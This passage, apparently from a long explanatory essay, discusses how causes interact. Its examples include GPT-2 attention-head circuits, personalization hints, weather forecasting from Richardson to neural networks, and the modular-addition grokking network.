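| L5H5 | detects repetition | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| L8H6 | inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

L9H6 helps when it is the only head restored, but replacing it in the original run improves the margin. Although it has the second-largest pure effect of all 144 heads, it ranks 142nd by the loss from replacing it.

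Ranking heads by pure effect leads to different mistakes. Replacing L8H6 causes a greater loss than replacing any other head, but L8H6 ranks only 133rd by pure effect. It passes on information about which name occurs twice, and the other prompt has no repeated name. Restoring L8H6 alone in a run on that prompt does little because the heads that would use its output are still running on the other prompt.

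The loss in the original run is a better guide to what happens if a head fails, while the pure effect is closer to what the head can do alone. Both measures are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the pure effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by more than its average size.

### Why similar prompts make interactions small

The size of the interaction is roughly the product of three quantities: how much the head's activation changes between the two prompts, how much everything around it changes, and how sharply the output curves between the two. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive an exact formula from these quantities.

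Suppose the output is the square of a total that starts at 10. If one part alone raises the total by 3, the output goes from 100 to 169, a rise of 69. If another part alone raises it by 4, the output rises by 96. Both together raise the output by 189, to 289, which is 24 more than the sum of the separate rises. This excess is the interaction between the parts. If both changes are a tenth as large, the separate rises are 6.09 and 8.16, and the joint rise is 14.49, only 0.24 more than their sum. The separate effects have shrunk to about a tenth of their original size, and the interaction to a hundredth.

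In a partial test of the formula, the researchers gradually moved the activations of six heads from one prompt's values to the other's and changed nothing else. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula implies when only one of the two changes varies. The formula also explains why, in 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues found almost no interaction in GPT-2 when they changed a single pronoun from "she" to "he".

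Using nearly identical prompts can make important heads hard to detect. If the second prompt only exchanges the two names, one name still occurs twice. The heads that detect repetition then do much the same thing on both prompts, so replacing their activations reveals little. With such prompts, all four repetition heads of one type would drop out of the top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the other prompt has no repetition.

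Interactions are also rare in some hand-built networks. Tracr translates a short computer program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers use these transformers to test methods for finding circuits, because they know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 of these networks and found that every interaction was essentially zero in 99 of them.

This is because Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the stream, and each operation uses only the variables it needs. Replacing one variable therefore affects only the operations that use it. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the two inputs, as when it compares two counts. Training puts no such restrictions on a network. A method that finds the right circuit in these hand-built networks has therefore passed a test that leaves out most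 of the interactions.

### Why removing every head did less damage

Interactions between groups of heads can be so large that replacing more heads lowers the margin less. Replacing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all 144 replaced on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

The other 118 heads explain the difference. Replacing them alone lowered the margin by 1.44, so they help when the circuit is working. Once the circuit has been replaced, they push towards the wrong name, and replacing them too raises the margin by 1.08. If the losses added, replacing all 144 heads would lower the margin by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19, about 2.5 more than it did.

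Researchers often judge a proposed circuit by replacing everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. Here that test gives a loss of 1.44, which shows how much the other heads contribute while the circuit is working, but the test does not show that the same heads do harm when the circuit fails.

### Telling a chain from a backup

When two heads are successive steps in a chain, disabling one reduces the effect of disabling the other. Replacing L5H5 alone causes a drop of 1.08, and replacing L8H6 alone causes a drop of 1.21. Replacing both causes a drop of 1.79, which is less than the sum of about 2.3. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the combined drop was smaller than the sum in all 36 pairs of a repetition head and an inhibition head.

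Backups show the opposite pattern, in which removing them together with the name movers causes a larger loss than the sum of the separate losses. Replacing the backup L10H2 causes a loss of 0.05 in the intact model but 0.31 once the name movers are removed. Comparing a joint loss with the sum of separate losses can therefore help distinguish an intermediate link from an alternative cause.

Removing two MLP layers together can have a smaller or larger effect than the sum of removing each alone. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete prompts about an event that lasted "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with an ending later than 41. In 2023 Michael Hanna and colleagues described the early MLP layers as mostly a chain. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the model's preference for correct endings after removing these layers singly and in pairs. Removing MLP 0 and MLP 2 together reduced the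 preference by 0.39 less than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect of a chain. But removing MLP 1 reduced it by 0.37, removing MLP 2 reduced it by 0.52, and removing both reduced it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the sum. MLP 2 therefore seems to compensate in part for MLP 1 when that layer is missing.

The comparison can mislead when one of the heads does harm. Removing the inhibition head L8H6 and the negative name mover L10H7 together leaves the margin 0.63 lower than their separate effects imply, but neither is a backup for the other. Removing L10H7 normally raises the margin by 1.25, but by only 0.62 when L8H6 is also removed, because much of L10H7's harm depends on L8H6. To interpret the result, one has to know whether each head helps or hurts.

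### Why the two studies disagree about backups

Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers and eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate losses. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied the same heads in the same model and found that three of the four backups most like name movers hardly interact with the actual name movers. Replacing the name movers changed the effect of each of those three backups by less than 0.02.

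Setting a head to zero removes more than replacing its activation with one from another prompt. Zeroing deletes everything the head adds to the residual stream, including anything it adds on every prompt. Replacement leaves that constant part in place and changes only what depends on the prompt. After replacement, a name mover may still copy a name, but one from the other prompt, and later heads might respond differently to a wrong name than to no name.

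The result also depends on which heads one counts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a figure for each backup's interaction with the name movers as a group. The eight figures sum to about 1.06, which is not negligible. But 0.60 of that comes from L11H2 and 0.26 from L10H2, neither of which is among the four that most resemble name movers. Those four account for only 0.11. L11H2 pushes the intact model toward the wrong name, and pushes it toward the right one only when the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues chose the original eight by a cutoff that they called arbitrary.

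Finally, Gong and colleagues' figure of 1.9 covers every interaction among eleven heads, including those between name movers, which the figures for single backups leave out. So both results can be correct, and the studies' findings about the model conflict less than they seem to.

An experiment that removed the same eleven heads by both methods and compared the same losses would show how much the removal method matters. Gong and colleagues partly tested this by repeating their ranking with other kinds of replacement, including activations taken at random from similar prompts. A randomly chosen backup head still ranked above a randomly chosen other head 96% of the time. But the ranking counts any change to the output, so it does not show how much of the margin each backup restores.

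### Two cues in one conversation

The causes can also be parts of the input. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, examined how hints about a user's race, gender or age affect the films a model recommends. The user never states these traits but might mention celebrating Kwanzaa or use the slang "no cap". Each conversation had a neutral version on the same topics, and both versions ended with a request for five films.

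To test whether the effects of hints add up, they wrote conversations with two hints of one kind and two of another, such as race and gender. For comparison, they wrote versions that kept one pair of hints and replaced the other with neutral remarks. They measured how much two lists of recommended films differed by comparing the films' plot summaries. In five models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the combined hints shifted the recommendations by 28 to 38% less than the sum of the separate shifts.

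Inside the models, the effects of the hints came closer to adding up. For each conversation, Yan and colleagues subtracted the activations on the neutral version from those on the version with hints. They then approximated the difference for the combined hints as a weighted sum of the differences for each hint alone. If the effects added exactly, both weights would be 1. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80.

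The weighted sums left a good deal unexplained. Across all the models and pairs of hints, the leftover was on average about 35% as long as the difference the sum was supposed to explain, compared with about 56% when only one of the two separate differences was used. Some improvement was guaranteed, because a second adjustable weight can never make this kind of fit worse. Better evidence that the match was real is that separate differences from another conversation explained almost nothing.

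Yan and colleagues warn that their internal and external measures are not directly comparable, so comparing them does not establish that the models add hints internally and then lose the addition at the output. They also warn that the departure from addition could come from the unexplained part of the activations, from later processing, or from both. The step from scores to titles may also matter, because a hint changes the list only if it lifts one title above another. A second hint that favours the same film might therefore change nothing.

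The sum can also hide how particular hints affect each other. In Llama-3-8B, hints that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of films associated with race by 26 percentage points if other hints suggested a woman, but by only 10 if they suggested a man. Across the models, only 12 of 405 comparisons for such differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

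If the internal signals were fully separate, removing the signal for one hint would not disturb the other. This held in some cases. Removing the gender signal from Mistral-7B lowered the share of films associated with gender by 17 percentage points and left the share associated with race almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race signal lowered the share associated with race by 13 points, but it also lowered the share associated with age by 10. Out of 18 attempts in three models, seven significantly reduced the content they targeted, and only three of those did so without disturbing the other kind.

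### A word and its grammatical class

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, asked whether a model represents "walk" as a verb by adding something for "walk" to something for verbs. They averaged the activations for each word in each class and split every average into four parts:

average for a word in a class = overall average + word effect + class effect + interaction

Suppose one of the numbers in the stream averages 2 for "walk" as a noun, 6 for "walk" as a verb, 1 for "talk" as a noun and 3 for "talk" as a verb. The overall average is 3. "Walk" averages 1 above that and verbs average 1.5 above it, so adding both differences to the overall average gives 5.5 for "walk" as a verb. The remaining 0.5 is the interaction, which arises because being a verb adds 4 to "walk" but only 2 to "talk".

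Houghton and colleagues applied this to 78 English words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and to 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. They used six models, the largest with 1.4 billion weights. At the start of each model, where "walk" has the same embedding in every sentence, the interaction made up less than 1% of the structure due to word and class. By the last layer it rose to 10 to 24% for nouns and verbs, and 5 to 9% for subjects and objects. The word effect was always the largest part.

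The interaction carried information about grammar. After Houghton and colleagues subtracted the word effect and the noun-verb difference shared by all words, a simple classifier could still separate a word's noun uses from its verb uses. It was right 94% of the time in one of the two largest models and 90% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers did not alter the interaction to see whether the output changed, so their results do not show that the models use this information.

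One reason for caution about Mill's second sign is that a complicated network may combine its inputs in a way that is not a sum, even when the regularity it has learned is additive. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language in which the effects of word and class on the next token's score simply added. Networks with a non-linear function developed a measurable interaction between the two in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The interaction was tiny, typically about half a percent of the structure in the widest networks. Networks without a non-linear function cannot develop an interaction from such a language.

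### How far the findings about GPT-2 apply to larger models

The detailed account of name movers, inhibition heads and backups applies to GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, and other models may not have the same heads or numbers. The more general finding, that a component's effect depends on the state of the others, also holds in some other models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ranking heads by pure effect gave different results from ranking them by loss in several families of trained models, though the size of the difference depended on the task.

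Interactions may matter more in larger models. In GPT-2 small, the two ways of ranking heads on the task with names had a correlation of 0.51. In GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many weights, the correlation was 0.15. But this evidence is weak because it comes from a few older models and tasks.

The evidence on backups is mixed. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. They removed the main heads for this task and used their method to choose others that should complete the circuit. These did better than randomly chosen heads in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five. Five or more wins out of eight would happen by chance about a third of the time.

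Their method also only weakly predicted how much each head repairs. In 11 of 12 tests on four mechanisms, heads that the method ranked highly tended to carry more of the repair. But the average rank correlation was only 0.12, far too low to predict what a particular head will do.

These experiments do not take especially long to run on a somewhat larger model. Gong and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes on one graphics processor. But the method requires someone to identify the main heads first. People had already done this by hand for one narrow behaviour in GPT-2 small, while a larger model has many more heads and behaviours for which nobody has done it.

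## Weather: known laws and outcomes that are hard to derive

Meteorologists have known the main laws of air and water for well over a century, whereas researchers have had only a few years to work out how the parts of a language model act together. The weather therefore gives a better idea of how much we can explain about a system once we know the laws governing its parts. We can also now check Mill's presumption that the laws of air and of water vapour explain why rain tends to follow a falling barometer.

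One way to test this is to calculate the weight of the vapour. A typical column of air contains about 25 kg of vapour above each square metre. Multiplying by gravity, 9.8 m/s², gives a pressure of 245 newtons per square metre, or about 2.5 hectopascals (hPa). The whole atmosphere exerts about 1,013 hPa, and a deep storm can lower that by 30 hPa or more. Losing all the vapour would account for less than a tenth of such a fall, and the amount of vapour usually increases before rain.

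Extra vapour could lower the pressure if it pushed out air, because a water molecule weighs less than an average molecule of air. A column over one square metre that gained 25 kg of vapour in this way would lose about 40 kg of air, and the net loss of 15 kg would lower the pressure by only 1.5 hPa. Nearly all of a large fall must therefore come from a loss of air, about 300 kg from the same column for a fall of 30 hPa.

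### From low pressure to rain

Meteorologists can now supply the steps that Mill lacked:

1. High above a growing storm, winds carry air out of the column faster than other winds bring it in near the ground. The column gets lighter and the barometer falls.
2. Near the ground, the Earth's rotation makes the wind circle the area of low pressure, but friction slows it and lets it spiral inwards. The air that flows in has nowhere to go but up.
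3. The rising air expands because there is less air above to squeeze it. Expanding takes energy, so the air cools by about 10 °C for every kilometre it rises.
4. At 20 °C, a cubic metre of air can contain about 17 grams of vapour before any condenses, but at 10 °C only about 9 grams. Once the air is cold enough, vapour condenses on specks of dust, salt or smoke. This releases heat, which helps the air to keep rising.
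5. A cloud droplet is about a fiftieth of a millimetre across, too small to fall far. A typical raindrop has about a million times its volume. Droplets reach that size by colliding and merging, or by way of ice crystals that take up vapour from the droplets around them.

The barometer's fall is an early effect of the circulation that also brings the rain. Someone who knows the steps can say when the rule will fail. In summer, the pressure over the Sahara is low, but the rising air is usually too dry to produce rain. On a mountainside, wind can push moist air upwards and cause rain while the barometer stays steady.

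Mill was right that the rule is derivative, but partly wrong about what it derives from. Rain can't be derived from the laws of air and vapour alone. The derivation also needs the specks in the air, friction and the Earth's rotation. Without the specks, vapour would not condense into droplets until the air held several times as much of it as it normally does.

### Richardson's forecast

For a long time, forecasters relied on observed regularities. Mill explained how to check one. In England, he wrote, westerly winds blow about twice as often as easterly ones, so if it also rains twice as often with a westerly wind, that is no reason to connect rain with westerly winds. The Irish meteorologist Peter Lynch describes how later forecasters drew pressure maps and used memory, experience and empirical rules to guess the next map. They thought mainly about how the wind would carry the existing weather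 along.

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate the weather from the laws of physics. He divided the air over central Europe into blocks, wrote down the pressure, wind, temperature and moisture for a morning in 1910, and worked out by hand how fast each was changing. He then multiplied each rate by the 21,600 seconds in six hours. The forecast, published in 1922, consisted of twenty numbers. One was a pressure rise of 145 hPa at a place in Bavaria, but American Scientist reports that the barometer there hardly moved.

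Richardson blamed his result on errors in his wind data. Others have often blamed long time steps, which can make errors grow out of control in this kind of calculation. According to the magazine, this cannot be the reason, because he took only one step.

A small error in the winds can cause a large error in the calculated surface pressure. Surface pressure is the weight of the column of air overhead, so it rises when more air flows into the column than out. If air enters one side of a 200 km wide column 1.3 metres per second faster than it leaves the other side, at every height, the pressure rises by about 140 hPa in six hours.

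Lynch programmed a computer to follow Richardson's method and got almost exactly the same numbers. *Richardson's Marvellous Forecast* traces the error to an imbalance between the pressures and the winds. In the real atmosphere, the two are usually close to balance, and the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure. Where they don't balance, the air sloshes back and forth in *gravity waves*, which resemble waves on a pond and are unrelated to gravitational waves. Richardson's data implied enormous gravity waves. He took the rate at which the pressure was changing at one instant of a wave and assumed it would continue for six hours. Someone who saw the sea rise a metre in a second as a wave came in could use the same method to predict a tide 21 km high.

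Lynch adjusted the starting data with a filter that removes fast oscillations and keeps slow changes. The same equations then gave a pressure change of less than 1 hPa. So Richardson's laws were sound, and the error was in the collocation, his account of where the air was and how it was moving.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast

Modern forecasters have far better data, but no data are perfect, and the atmosphere is chaotic, like the motion of three bodies under gravity. Every tenfold improvement in measurements of the Solar System extends predictions by about the same amount of time, but each improvement in atmospheric measurements extends forecasts by less than the one before, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones.

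Suppose an error in eddies of a certain size takes a day to spoil the forecast for eddies twice as large. In one standard description of turbulence, an error in eddies half that size takes 63% as long to spoil the forecast for the next size up. Observing these smaller eddies therefore extends the forecast by 0.63 of a day, observing the next smaller size adds 0.40, and so on. Even if observers could keep measuring smaller eddies without limit, the forecast for the largest eddies in this example would be spoiled after 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … = 2.7 days.

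In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used two detailed physics-based models to estimate that day-to-day weather outside the tropics can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. Reducing the errors in today's starting data to a tenth of their current size would extend forecasts by up to five days, with much less improvement for thunderstorms.

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim questioned that limit in 2025, using GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained to forecast the weather. They adjusted each starting state until GraphCast's forecast matched what had later happened. The adjustments cut the error after ten days by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. However, choosing a starting state this way requires knowing the outcome. The adjustments also helped a different network much less, so some of them may have compensated for GraphCast's faults. Such networks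 may also be unable to reveal the limit. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that one of them did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors.

Sensitivity to the starting state can also be useful. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for small changes to a storm's starting conditions that would turn it into a different storm. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. When they slightly changed its starting conditions, their model produced a storm that turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar changes for four other hurricanes. Emergency planners could use storms like these to prepare for events nobody has seen, provided the real atmosphere would behave as the model does.

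### Clouds that fall between the grid points

A weather model calculates one value of each quantity for each block of air. In a leading global model, these blocks are about 9 km across, while many clouds are only a kilometre wide. The average humidity of a block does not determine whether it contains a cloud. If half of a block is at 80% of the humidity needed for condensation and the other half is at 105%, the average is 92.5%, and a calculation based on that average would miss the cloud in the more humid half.

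Modellers therefore add rules that estimate the effect of small clouds from the averages. In one long-used rule, clouds start to form when the average humidity *h* passes a threshold *h*₀, and the cloudy fraction of the block is:

cloud fraction = 1 − √((1 − *h*)/(1 − *h*₀))

With a threshold of 0.8, a block at 90% humidity is 29% cloudy, and one at 95% is half cloudy. Modellers choose a threshold that gives realistic clouds rather than deriving it from the physics of droplets, so this is an empirical law inside a model that otherwise rests on known physics. A threshold that works in today's climate may be wrong in a warmer one.

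### Dividing a storm's rain among its causes

Meteorologists can also use weather models to do experiments they can't do on the real atmosphere, such as running the same storm without the mountains. In 1993 Uri Stein and Pinhas Alpert described a method called *factor separation*, which combines the results of such experiments using the interaction formula given earlier. They demonstrated it on the rain from a Mediterranean cyclone, with mountains as one factor and the heat and moisture rising from the surface as the other.

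In an invented example, a place gets 4 mm of rain with neither factor, 10 mm with mountains alone, 7 mm with surface heat and moisture alone, and 25 mm with both. The mountains add 6 mm and the surface adds 3 mm. The interaction adds the remaining 12 mm (25 − 10 − 7 + 4), almost half the rain. Such an interaction would make physical sense, because mountains force air upwards and moister air yields more rain when it rises.

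Interactions between factors can account for almost all of an effect. Meteorologists simulated a cyclone that formed near Genoa in March 1982 and found that it did not form without the terrain. Any other factor that only strengthened the cyclone would therefore have no effect by itself, and under this method its whole contribution would count as an interaction with the terrain.

A factor's estimated effect also depends on what replaces it in the simulation. In a study of how a city affects the rain nearby, the simulations "without the city" had land like the surrounding countryside, and those "without the hills" had smoothed hills rather than flat ground. Using flat ground might have changed the hills' share of the rain. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, two simulations can also diverge by chance, so the differences between them are more reliable for the first day or two of a storm, or as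 averages over many runs.

### Forecasting without the equations

Since about 2022, neural networks have forecast the weather without using the equations of physics. Most of them learn from ERA5, a record of the global atmosphere since 1940 that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reconstructed from observations. The network typically learns to predict the atmosphere six hours later, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own prediction as the next starting point. The laws of physics still influence the forecasts indirectly, because ECMWF used a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations.

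Once trained, the networks run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based models. ECMWF began running one alongside its physics-based model in February 2025, and the American weather agency NOAA followed in December. The networks still depend on the older methods for their starting data.

Tropical cyclones are a good test because they matter a great deal and take up only about 0.5% of the points in a global simulation. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three neural networks with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. For 41 storms in 2025, two Google DeepMind models often forecast the storm's position better than the ensemble did: FGN about 90% of the time, and an operational version of GenCast 78% of the time. But both underestimated the strongest winds, and the ensemble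 was closer.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces a newer model, WeatherNext Cyclones, and reports that for storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as those leading operational models made a day or more later. The model learned from a database of past cyclones as well as from global weather data, which may be why it avoided the weakness that Chalumeau and colleagues found. For weather extremes more generally, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* finds that AI models do worse than physics-based ones when records are broken.

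### Does a learned model respond like the atmosphere?

A network could forecast well by matching patterns and still respond absurdly to conditions unlike any in its training data. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather for this. They started from an average atmosphere, smoother than any real day's, and cancelled the changes the network would have made to it at each step. Then they added a disturbance in one place, so that any later changes came from the disturbance.

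The effects of a local change spread outwards at realistic speeds, although the researchers had expected them to appear all over the world at once, since nothing in the model's training ruled that out. When they warmed the air over part of the tropics by a tenth of a degree a day, a chain of waves developed over about three weeks and reached far into both hemispheres. A dip in the high-altitude pressure pattern over the winter Pacific grew into storms with fronts, but the same experiment in summer produced much weaker storms.

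The most telling experiment concerned the balance that was missing from Richardson's data. Hakim and Masanam put a dip in the height of one pressure level, 100 metres deep at its centre, and added no wind, a state that hardly ever occurs outside the tropics. After an hour, air was flowing towards the centre at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it was moving at 10 metres per second and had turned to the right, as the Earth's rotation requires in the northern hemisphere. After six hours it was blowing almost along the lines of equal height, and the dip had shrunk to 58 metres. At the equator, where the rotation has little effect on horizontal winds, the wind turned more slowly.

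They also placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Only those with pressure more than about 5 hPa below their surroundings grew quickly into hurricanes. When they reran one of the fast-growing systems with all the water vapour removed at the start, it died away. That agrees with physics, since condensing vapour powers a hurricane. But it is weaker evidence than the wind experiment, because a completely dry atmosphere is such an unusual input that a network might fail to produce a storm for other reasons.

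Hakim and Masanam concluded that Pangu-Weather had encoded realistic physics. They compared its behaviour with theory and earlier studies, and the agreement was mostly qualitative. They did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model.

### Withholding the strongest storms

The disturbances in those experiments had unusual shapes but were not unusually strong. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network could forecast storms more intense than any in its training data. This comes close to a direct test of Mill's warning that an empirical law can be relied on only where people have checked it.

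The researchers used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, an early weather network that takes relatively little computing to train. Tropical cyclones are stronger when the pressure at their centre is lower, so they removed every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This excluded roughly the Category 3 to 5 storms on the five-point hurricane scale, and a quarter of the data. To check that any failure was not merely due to having less data, they made another training set of the same size by removing only moments without strong storms. In two further sets, they removed the strong storms from a single ocean region. They trained five networks on each of these sets and five on the full data, 25 in all, each starting from different random weights.

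The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, the study's limit for Category 5. The study's limits differ from the usual ones because ERA5 underestimates the strength of cyclones. For each storm, every network was run from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Missing from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
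| A quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About the same |
| Strong tropical storms everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in the western Pacific | Many there fell well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | Many there fell well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is an example of the failure. Its winds increased by 140 km an hour in a single day. Nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on strong storms reached Category 5, about a day late. All the forecasts from networks trained without strong storms first weakened the hurricane, then strengthened it slowly, and kept its central pressure above 980 hPa for the full five days. When Sun and colleagues started these networks from storms that were already very strong, the networks weakened them towards the range in the training data.

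A forecaster could not have detected the problem from the usual scores, because the networks trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Their error was also especially dangerous, since they confidently forecast a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming.

Mill's warning covered changes of place as well as of circumstance, and the last two rows of the table refine it. A network trained on strong storms from elsewhere, but none from the western Pacific, could still forecast some strong storms there. It forecast three of the 13 Pacific storms about as well as the network trained on all the data. Cyclones in the two regions work in much the same way, so the change of place mattered less than the change of strength.

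The training set without strong tropical storms still contained many winter storms from outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but low pressure alone did not help. Those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing vapour, and low pressure is a much less reliable sign of strong wind outside the tropics. Whether a new case is close enough to the old ones therefore depends on the mechanism, and judging that requires some knowledge of the derivation. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines learning from other regions in the case of the record rain that fell on Dubai in 2024.

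Building in more physics might not have prevented the failure. Around a cyclone, the inward push of the pressure nearly balances the outward effects of the circling wind and the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts did not maintain this balance, but the networks that forecast strong storms well maintained it no better than those that failed. Sun and colleagues concluded that the missing examples were the main cause.

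Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old network and one kind of extreme. They expect newer networks to have the same limitation because those networks learn in a similar way, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for rainfall. A network called StormGen was trained without the most severe storms, then generated 32 versions of each of them from the storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm. Many of these versions were longer and more intense than any storm in the training data. This task is easier than the one Sun and colleagues set, because StormGen was instructed to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to predict whether a storm will become extreme.

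### Looking for physics inside the networks

A network that has learned something like the laws of cyclones may show signs of it in its activations. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, looked for such signs in GraphCast. GraphCast represents the globe as 40,962 connected points, each with a list of 512 numbers that 16 layers update in turn. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each list from the eighth layer as a combination of at most 32 features out of 4,096.

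One feature was active mainly at tropical cyclones, in every major ocean region. As a cyclone detector it scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the best single number from the original lists scored 0.01. Two other features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs. The network may have inferred the ice from its effect on the air, but MacMillan and Ouellette stress that they showed only a correlation. Anything that follows the seasons will correlate with sea ice to some degree, and features from an untrained GraphCast also had daily and yearly cycles. Some features had no physical meaning and followed the pattern of points that GraphCast uses for the globe.

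They then changed the cyclone feature at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. Larger increases made the predicted storm stronger, and larger reductions made it weaker. The path stayed roughly the same, and the storm still died out over land. With moderate changes, the wind and pressure shifted together and stayed in balance around the eye. The largest increase, 50%, produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

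This is better evidence than the correlation with sea ice, because the experiment changed the proposed link and the forecast changed as a result. But MacMillan and Ouellette could not tell whether the balance came from the feature itself or from later layers correcting the disturbance. Such a correction would be a form of self-repair, which researchers have found in language models. They also did not trace what activates the feature, so it explains how GraphCast can be made to predict a stronger hurricane, but not yet how GraphCast predicts a hurricane in the first place.

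Such work is still rare, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes, and its methods are not settled. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) proposes a sparse autoencoder that gives each feature its own adjustable curve relating the network's activations to the feature's strength, because simple weighted sums may miss some of the physical patterns.

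## From components to the behaviour of a whole network

Researchers have come much closer to a full derivation for small networks that do a single task than for large ones such as GraphCast. The best-known small network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, a task called *modular addition*. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12 in place of 113, so seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock.

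### A network that adds by turning

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on this task. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and it eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too. Its method is easiest to follow on a clock face:

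1. Turn each number into a position on a circle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. The embedding stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. Combine the two positions. The attention heads and the MLP layer use the rules cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. For 9 and 7 these give −0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of 120 degrees, which is four o'clock.
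3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that position. Four o'clock scores 1, three and five o'clock score 0.87, and ten o'clock scores −1.
4. Do the same on several circles at once and add up the scores.

The last step is necessary because a single circle can produce near-ties. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. Adding 8 therefore moves it 112/113 of a turn on the first circle, almost back to where it started. On that circle alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right answer scores 5.

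The scores from the circles add together, but the second step multiplies, so the effect of one input depends on the other. Mill's composition of causes covers only some of this derivation, but all of it follows from the components.

Several experiments support the account. A formula made of five cosines, one per circle, explained 95% of the variation in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula based on a single circle captured most of the activity, and replacing all 433 with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one circle's contribution to the logits made the network perform much worse. Keeping only the five circles' contributions reduced the network's *loss* by 70%, where loss is a measure of error that is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability.

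The account also explained the network's delayed improvement on new pairs, known as *grokking*. The network got the training pairs right early on but kept failing on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it quickly learned to answer them. Nanda and colleagues measured how well saved copies of the network did when they kept only the five circles. These results began to improve well before the test results did. The circles had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400, while the network still relied partly on memorised answers. From about pass 9,400, a rule that continually shrinks the weights removed most of what remained of the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

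They could define this measure only because they already knew the finished algorithm, and they could not use the measure to predict when the drop would come. The analysis also took a lot of manual work.

### One task, several mechanisms

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some other networks add by averaging the two positions instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between 9 and 7 on the clock lies in the direction of 8 o'clock, or 240 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 480 degrees, which is again 4 o'clock. They called this the "pizza" algorithm and the earlier one the "clock". The pizza algorithm has a weakness when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction.

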